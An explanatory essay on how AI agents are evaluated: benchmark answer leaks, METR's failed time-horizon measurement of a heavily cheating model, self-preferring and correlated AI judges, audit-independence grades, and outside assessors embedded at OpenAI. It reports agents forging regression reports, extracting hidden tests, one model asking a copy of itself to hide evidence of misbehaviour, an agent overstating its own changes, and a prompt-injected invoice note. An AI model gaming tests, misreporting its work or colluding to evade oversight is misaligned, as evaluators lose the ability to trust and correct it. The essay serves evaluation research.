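Houlamy and colleagues also made an exception for regression tests, which check that a program's existing features still work. DeepSWE has thousands of these, and rewriting them all would have been expensive. In 87 of its 112 converted tasks, SplitBench accepts the original test program's report on these tests, and the agent's code could forge that report. The agent must still produce correct values for the new feature, but it could hide that it had broken an existing one.

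### Answers that are already public

SplitBench cannot hide answers that a benchmark has already published. Both benchmarks in the study are public, including their tests, so an agent may have seen the answers in training or may find them online. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to work out which records belonged to the same customer. It found the correct groupings in the benchmark's public files, put them into the required format and received full marks, the same score as another agent that did the work honestly.

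As with the copied calendar program, only evidence of how the agent worked could distinguish these runs, and the agent's own record may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues found that an AI model given the task, the record and the score identified cheating with only 36% accuracy. Their full system, which also used records from the computers running the test, gave a verdict in about seven-eighths of cases and was right in 96% of those.

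SplitBench keeps a trusted log of every request the agent sends to its model, which a person or another program could review. Houlamy and colleagues advise against letting such a review change the verdict automatically, because the agent writes part of the record and could mislead the reviewer.

A benchmark can avoid the problem by never publishing its test inputs, but then outsiders cannot look for weak tests. *SWE-ABS* could identify thousands of wrong solutions only because the original tests were available. One compromise is to publish each set of tests after replacing it, though readers would learn about the errors only after relying on the scores.

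## METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator can take no money from the company it tests and hide the tests from the agent, yet still fail to get a usable score, as METR did when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR (2026) tested Sol on METR's own software tasks and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Sol included code in its intermediate submissions for one task that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A grader that kept the answers inaccessible to the model, as SplitBench does, might have prevented some of this, but METR had to decide how to score the attempts it already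 had.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model may take much less time, or more.

To calculate the horizon, METR first records how long skilled people take to do each task, or estimates the time if nobody has finished it. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

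chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

This gave a fairly clear result for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, when METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to just under six hours. But the tasks were soon becoming too easy for new models. According to METR's description of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks used for Sol took people eight hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, added in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. Cotra gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval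 from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Short tasks do little to narrow such an interval. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours should complete 96% of half-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 71 hours should complete 99%. On 16-hour tasks, the predicted rates are 41% and 82%. The estimate for a strong model therefore depends mostly on a few long tasks, so cheating on several of them can decide the result.

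### Three rules for counting a cheated task

METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

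The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Errors in the human times matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. How cheating is counted also seems to have mattered less for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Its horizon was 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success, according to *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report.

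An invented example with ten attempts shows how the rules can diverge this much:

| Human time | What the agent did | Cheating as failure | Cheating dropped | Cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Solved it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 hour | Solved it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 hours | Solved it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 hours | Solved it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6 hours | Solved it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
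| 10 hours | Cheated | Fail | – | Pass |
| 15 hours | Cheated | Fail | – | Pass |
| 20 hours | Cheated | Fail | – | Pass |
| 30 hours | Cheated | Fail | – | Pass |
| 60 hours | Tried and failed | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Passes turn to failures between** | | **6 and 10 hours** | **6 and 60 hours** | **30 and 60 hours** |

Dropping the cheated attempts is not a neutral choice, because here it removes all the data between 6 and 60 hours, and the horizon could be almost anywhere in that gap. Similarly, without Sol's cheated attempts, METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

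Dropping cheated attempts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries ten 16-hour tasks, solves the four it can, and cheats on five of the other six. Dropping the cheated attempts leaves four passes and one failure, a success rate of 80%, while counting them as failures gives 40%. But if the agent cheats wherever cheating is easy, whether or not it could have done the work, dropping those attempts mainly loses information.

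Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But the resulting 11.3 hours is not a firm minimum, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success under all three rules. Counting detected cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Those attempts are evidence of a different ability, finding and exploiting software flaws, which matters for judging what an agent could do against a company's defences.

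A fourth option is to fix the flaw and run the task again. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. It found 11 problems that the model had solved in an unintended way, blocked the leaked answers and reran the problems. The model still got eight right, so marking all 11 wrong would have been too harsh. For a different configuration of the model, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong without rerunning the problems. In both cases the score fell by only 0.24 percentage points, because BrowseComp has more than a thousand problems. METR has far fewer long tasks, and repairing one probably takes more work than blocking a web page. A model might also find another flaw on the rerun.

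Evaluators should choose a rule before they see the results, for the same reason that a registered report fixes the analysis in advance. METR already had a standard rule and published the alternatives beside it. A company announcing its own score could have picked whichever of the three numbers suited it.

### The evidence METR used instead

METR judged Sol's capabilities from its scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It also believed that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

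OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had an interest in the model being judged below the threshold. METR reported no sign that the scores were wrong, and OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to understate them, since it uses high scores to sell its models. But an evaluator who relies on the producer's scores cannot rule out the mistakes and selective reporting that an outside evaluation is supposed to catch.

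The trend did not depend on OpenAI's honesty. Cotra's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, was about 12 hours. If the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, it would have reached about 27 hours by late June, inside METR's 5-to-40-hour interval and far below 270 hours. The trend is a reasonable guide when the tests are inconclusive, but it cannot help detect a model that has jumped ahead, because it would give the same prediction for any leading model released that month.

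METR could also read Sol's raw reasoning, the text the model writes while working on a task. Reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether an agent went looking for the answer or came across it by accident. It is less useful if a company trains its model to write harmless-looking reasoning, and METR praised OpenAI for not doing this.

METR found the openness of Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and other incidents and told METR about them, so METR thought more dangerous tendencies would probably come to light too. In some incidents, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

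This reasoning makes a falling cheating rate hard to interpret. The company may have fixed the problem, or the model may have become better at hiding it. METR acknowledged that evaluators cannot determine which through an ordinary evaluation before release. Doing so would require much deeper access to the company's internal systems.

### Stating the rules and hiding the answers

METR also said that the prompts it gives a model and the exact wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats. A high rate may therefore come partly from the instructions. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for Sol's behaviour in ordinary work, blaming overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of "interpreting user instructions too permissively". When OpenAI had Sol redo its employees' real coding tasks, in about one task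 in 400 the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

If an agent treats anything not forbidden as allowed, the obvious remedy is to forbid more, and Anthropic has some evidence that this works. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 was supposed to refuse requests to modify a booking, but it found indirect ways to make the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated its intent to prevent "any path to modification". The new wording clarified what was forbidden without giving away any answers.

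Clear rules also reduce arguments about what counts as cheating. The customer-service benchmark marked Claude's indirect solutions as failures, while Anthropic presented them as creative problem solving when it announced the model. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, so if the task is vague, the evaluator must decide afterwards what it disallowed. A company can then reasonably complain that nobody had included the rule in the agent's instructions.

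On the other hand, a rule can teach an agent what the evaluator checks. The instruction "do not open the folder called hidden_tests" reveals that the folder exists, and the agent may conclude that other ways of getting the answers are acceptable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in another OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Evaluators should therefore be careful about describing how they detect cheating, even when they are open about the rules.

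A better rule would be "solve the task as described, and do not look for the tests, the answers or the grading code by any route". This covers methods the evaluator has not thought of, without revealing where the files are or who is watching. Similarly, managers in a financial audit know the accounting standards but not which invoices the auditor will pick.

A clear rule is not enough to stop an agent from cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 often cheated despite an instruction not to modify the tests, although a rule might work better on tasks the agent can complete without cheating. The agent might also behave well only when someone states the rule, which most customers will not think to do.

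An evaluator can deal with this by running the tasks with both wordings. Suppose an agent cheats on 20 of 100 tasks under ordinary instructions and on two when the instructions state the rule. With only two disputed attempts, the three ways of counting would give nearly the same score, so the second run is the better measure of ability. The first run better predicts how the agent will behave for a customer who gives vague instructions, so publishing only the second would make the agent look more trustworthy than it is.

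### METR's evaluations after Sol

METR might have struggled to give Sol a precise horizon even if the model had never cheated. Less than three weeks earlier, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on that model's abilities and did not find one. METR did not blame cheating for this, but said it needed more hard tasks. It also relied partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

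For Anthropic's next models, METR used a handful of varied tasks and asked the narrower question of how much the models could speed up AI research. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published in September, used five tasks over ten working days. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, or whether its aims and behaviour are what its developers intended.

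One of the five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Five tasks are too few for a time-horizon curve, but the speedrun lets an evaluator rerun and time the agent's finished program, and give credit for a small improvement even if the agent never reaches a pass mark. An agent could still cheat, for example by training the small model on the text used to check it. An evaluator could detect this by checking the small model on different text, but not by repeating the run.

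METR has also used the speedrun to compare costs. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending beyond which an agent becomes more expensive than people working on the same problem. Human competitors had sped up the training in steps of about 1%, each at an estimated cost of $2,500. With up to $10,000 of computing, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 1 to 1.5%. This measure avoids sorting attempts into passes and failures, but it covers only one kind of research.

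METR also came to rely more on the companies. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what METR knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, which could expose a badly wrong claim only about the abilities they covered. In November, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, citing mainly the speedrun and information from Anthropic.

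Later that month METR returned to the time horizon with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This makes the highest estimate for Sol hard to believe, since an older OpenAI model is unlikely to have had a horizon nearly seven times as long. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks.

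The update also included work with no answer key. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent cannot steal the answer to such a task because nobody has written one. But the score depends on the researchers' opinions, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that another group of experts might have ranked the same designs quite differently.

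## AI judges that share a model with the agent they judge

Human experts like METR's researchers are too slow and expensive to grade everything an agent does, so developers often give the job to a second agent. The first agent writes a program or a report, and the second reads it and approves it or sends it back. Both may run on the same model, or on models that one company trained in much the same way, even if their duties look properly separated because they have different instructions and no access to each other's files.

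Suppose a model has wrongly learned that every fourth year is a leap year, and an agent using it writes a calendar program that treats 1900 as a leap year. A judge that uses the same model may approve the program because it applies the same wrong rule, so its approval would not be independent evidence that the program is correct.

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that common software for building agents hides this problem because it treats a second agent's opinion like a database result. In one of their examples, an agent concludes that a task should have priority, and another agent replies that the analysis is correct. The software then marks the conclusion as "validated", although neither agent has observed anything new. They want the software to distinguish tools that observe something, such as a sensor or a database query, from tools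 that generate claims, such as another language model.

The argument is conceptual, with no reported experiment. A second reading can be useful even without a new observation, since a careful reader can find a mistake in a proof. Its value depends on how often both readers miss the same mistake.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. The researchers compared two ranks for the same answer:

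self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. For example, a model that ranks its own answer third when the other judges rank it fifth on average has a bias of two places. Writing good answers doesn't in itself give a model a high bias, because every judge ranks the same answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

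A model can favour its own work without recognising it. If it has learned something false about a drug, it may include the false claim in its answer and then mark that claim correct when it acts as the judge.

The bias also appears when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs passed particular tests and compared their answers with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had.

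Part of this gap may exist because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were similarly hard to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. For nine of the other eleven models, the ratio was below 2 even without this adjustment.

On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many out of 100, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Two Llama models were less likely to overrate their own answers than answers from unrelated models. These figures are less certain because the researchers had no correct answers to check against and used the majority vote of five AI judges instead.

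A judge may also favour answers from other models in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of older models, with no judge grading its own answers. They warn against measuring bias by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others. By that measure, Qwen seemed to favour its family by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Llama by 3.4 and Gemma by 8.4.

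One likely cause of this favouritism is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it reads, and these probabilities were roughly twice as high for text from the judge's own model family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%, but a statistical adjustment does not prove that familiarity causes the bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports this explanation. The judges scored selections instead of written answers, so there was little writing style to recognise, and self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. When the selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

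By contrast, showing the models' names in Ansari and colleagues' medical test slightly weakened the bias. Perhaps a product name is a weaker cue than the label "yours". Either way, hiding names, as double-blind peer review does, cannot remove a bias that comes from the text itself.

The size of the bias varies with the task and the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, compared judges' scores with human labels and with the scores of unrelated judges, and found favouritism in most pairs of related models. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of favouritism. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias for its own judges and tasks, which it can do by having unrelated judges score the same answers.

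### Nine judges and about two votes

Because a single judge may favour related models, developers can have models from several companies vote. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a panel of five reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Even without favouritism, a panel can be wrong because unrelated models often make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges were wrong 28% to 36% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 94% of the pairs. It was right on 72.0%, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs,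 compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent.

Combining judges from different companies barely reduced the overlap in their mistakes. The correlation between two judges' mistakes averaged about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike.

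Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But when Kohli looked only at the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth fewer than three independent judges. The human labellers' mistakes seemed less alike, though Kohli could estimate this only roughly.

The models in this test are no longer the newest, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge and found that the two kinds also tended to make errors on the same cases. This overlap could mean that the judges share a fault, or that the human labels follow conventions nobody told the judges about.

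### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, work out what this overlap costs an audit. Let a be the chance that the agent misses a fault, b the chance that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means there is no connection between them. Then:

chance both miss = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

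If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, the results are:

| Correlation | Faults both miss | Share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The last column matters most, because an auditor adds nothing by finding faults that the agent has already caught. At a correlation of 0.44, an auditor that finds 90% of all faults finds only half of those the agent missed.

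A second formula, which Kohli also uses, gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the sentence pairs, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. On another task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2.0

A hundred such judges would be worth only 2.2, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

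Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this correlation to audits of agents, but Kohli measured it on short questions with fixed answers. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it holds for such audits.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. One way to make software safer is to have several teams write the same program independently, run all the versions and take the majority answer. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 versions written independently from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

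Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier that this can happen without shared code because some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and no version ever fails on them, while each version fails on a random half of the hard ones. Each version then fails on 5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.25% of them. They actually fail together on 2.5%, ten times as often.

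AI judges that share a model can miss the same faults because of a flaw in the model or because the faults are hard to find. Adding copies of the model helps only with the hard faults, which each extra judge has some chance of finding. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of judges cannot distinguish these cases. If each judge misses 10% of faults and the correlation between judges' misses is 0.44, nine judges would all miss about 4.6% of faults if they share a flaw, but 0.9% if the faults are only hard to find.

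Kohli's panel allows a rough test of the two explanations. Given the panel's average error rate and correlation, the shared-flaw explanation predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 16% of the sentence pairs, while a standard model of varying difficulty predicts about 5%. The actual figure was 5.1%, so varying difficulty explains the panel's errors better, though nine copies of one model might behave differently.

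A large panel can therefore be useful if any disagreement sends the item to a person, although this requires a lot of human review. Kohli's judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. A person who checked all of these would still have missed 29 pairs on which the judges all gave the same wrong answer.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander object to calling an audit simply "independent" or not. They give it three grades from 0 to 3:

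| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools and safeguards | The agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The company running the agent, or its model provider |
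| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before they enter the log |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only somebody who defeats the protected hardware |

The first grade mostly concerns separation of interest, like the rules on auditors' financial ties. The second concerns separation of faults, and the third control over the records. An audit reaches grade 2 for evidence if outsiders hold proof of what a signed log contained, so nobody can rewrite it later. For grade 3, special hardware must also prove which software produced the records.

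The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the audited agent's model and relies on the agent's own account, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. A company that won't disclose its model can get at most 1 for what the auditor shares with the agent.

These grades do not cover whether the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page, usually after reaching a limit of about eight megabytes. A genuine record of part of a page can still mislead an auditor about the rest.

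### A calculated audit of an invoice-checking agent

To show how the grades interact, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders and delivery records and flags any mismatch. In one kind of fault, a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent ignore a mismatch. In another, somebody submits an invoice twice with different payment details. In a third, an operator later rewrites the log of flagged invoices.

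For faults the agent has missed, they calculate:

chance that the audit reveals a fault = (chance of reporting it, once found) × (chance of finding it) × (1 if a usable record exists, otherwise 0)

The first two factors are DeAngelo's. The third is there because even a skilled and honest auditor cannot find a change that left no trace. The results for five audits are:

| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log |
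|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, different technology, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Grade 2 for everything | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90% |

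These figures follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of a real system. For example, they assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, and that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. That auditor then finds only 9.9% of what the agent missed, and multiplying this by the 60% reporting rate gives 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

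The 51.6% is also uncertain because it is based on the assumption that a panel of models from different suppliers shares only 5% of its misses with the agent, far less than Kohli's results suggest. With a share closer to Kohli's, the 51.6% falls to 30.6%.

On these assumptions, an internal team using different technology does about six times as well on the hidden instruction as an outside firm using the agent's own model family. This comparison may understate how much it matters who pays the auditor, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it finds. That figure looks too high where auditors compete for clients. When plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported far fewer violations than repeat measurements showed.

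The calculation also omits anything the human auditors find themselves. It doesn't count false alarms either, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would get a perfect score for finding faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing their assumptions with measurements by planting faults in test agents and counting how many each kind of auditor finds.

### When the lowest grade misleads

The case for using the lowest grade is that somebody who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness, such as an auditor who can be bribed, a mistake that both models make, or a log that can be altered. Averaging the grades would let a strong score in one area hide a zero in another. The average rated an audit above its calculated worst case in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

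Ghanem and Al-Bander also report several results that count against their rule:

- Multiplying the three grades exaggerated in only 16% of cases and ranked the audits slightly better. They prefer the lowest grade partly because it is easier to read and understates an audit's value less often.
- A 2 for the auditor's control need not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. Splitting one level into two would change an audit's overall grade without changing the audit.
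- The internal team with different technology gets an overall grade of 1, and the audit with a 2 for everything gets a 2. But the internal team is more likely to reveal the hidden instruction, and it also has the better worst case, 51.6% against 45.8%.
- Audits with an overall grade of 1 have worst cases ranging from 0% to 51.6%.

These problems are partly built in, because the model multiplies three factors but the overall grade reflects only one of them. An audit with grades of 1, 1 and 1 gets the same overall grade as one with 1, 3 and 3, although the second is much better. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and they treat their suggested minimums for high-risk systems as placeholders until somebody has measured real audits.

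### Evaluators that read outside records

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when an evaluator can see the result of an agent's work as well as the work itself. They had an agent repeatedly edit a website to increase signups. A separate program simulated the visitors and counted signups, and the researchers checked that the agent could not access this program.

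They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. In the first, the agent's own report was enough. In the second, a stronger AI model read the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject any change without good evidence. In the third, the evaluator kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Each arrangement ran three times for six rounds, which makes 18 proposed changes per arrangement:

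| Evaluator | Changes kept | Kept changes that reduced signups | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 | 10 (56%) | 76.7 |
| Stronger AI judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 86.7 |
| Outside count of signups | 8 | 0 (by definition) | 113.0 |

The site began with an average of 33.3 signups, so all three arrangements improved it. The agent said that all 54 of its changes would help, but 30 did not. Its early changes, such as removing unnecessary steps, helped a lot. Later ones often looked sensible but made the site worse. When the agent's own judgment was enough to approve a change, signups peaked at an average of 95 and then fell by a fifth.

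The AI judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected three of the eight changes that would have increased signups. In one round it approved a new banner and a list of benefits because they seemed to make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23. The judge could read the whole page but could not know how visitors would respond to it.

A second task supports this explanation. The agent had to meet five written requirements that the judge could check by reading the page, such as including an email field and using 40 to 80 words. On this task, the same judge accepted no unproductive changes. The agent's own report was still unreliable, since half of the changes the system kept because of it achieved nothing.

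The outside count is zero by design, because that evaluator rejected every change that failed to increase signups. The difference in final signups is more informative, but three runs are too few to be sure of the ranking. Telling the agent only whether each change had passed worked about as well (a final average of 110) as also telling it the signup numbers (113). The benefit therefore seems to come more from rejecting bad changes than from giving the agent extra information.

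Park and Choi also chose how the simulated visitors would respond, including a penalty for heavy pages. With different visitors, the judge might have done better or worse. Real signups are slower and noisier, so a strict rule could reject good changes by chance.

An outside record can also measure the wrong thing. In one round, the agent removed the step that verified email addresses. Signups rose, so the change counted as an improvement in the experiment, but the AI judge rejected it because it would let in unverified users. A real company might well have agreed with the judge. An evaluator could use the signup count to check whether a change worked and the judge to look for harm that the count leaves out.

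## Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Some of the best evidence about an AI model is on its developer's computers, including transcripts from training and records of what the model did while the developer's staff used it. Outsiders can see this evidence only if the company lets them. An embedded assessor is a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI company to assess it, with access to its internal systems.

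OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

| Organisation | What it assesses | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
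|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and access to some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) | Samples of transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model from that run |
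| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

METR also has a preliminary agreement to test how well OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaving models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

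Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desk space, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR does not accept payment for evaluations either. Goodfire's position is less clear, because its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

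### What Altman and Anthropic had promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised more than this on 12 September. He said OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, with desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Anthropic had just pledged the same level of access, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 22 September OpenAI said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

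Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

Anthropic's plan has a different weakness, which is its commercial ties to the evaluator. It chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and in January it bought Faculty, the London firm leading the evaluation. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet.

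The contract is worth about $200 million a year on average, nearly four times what Enron paid Arthur Andersen in 2000. That would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty's staff probably depend on this client much more than Accenture as a whole does, as Andersen's partners on the Enron account did.

### Who sets the scope

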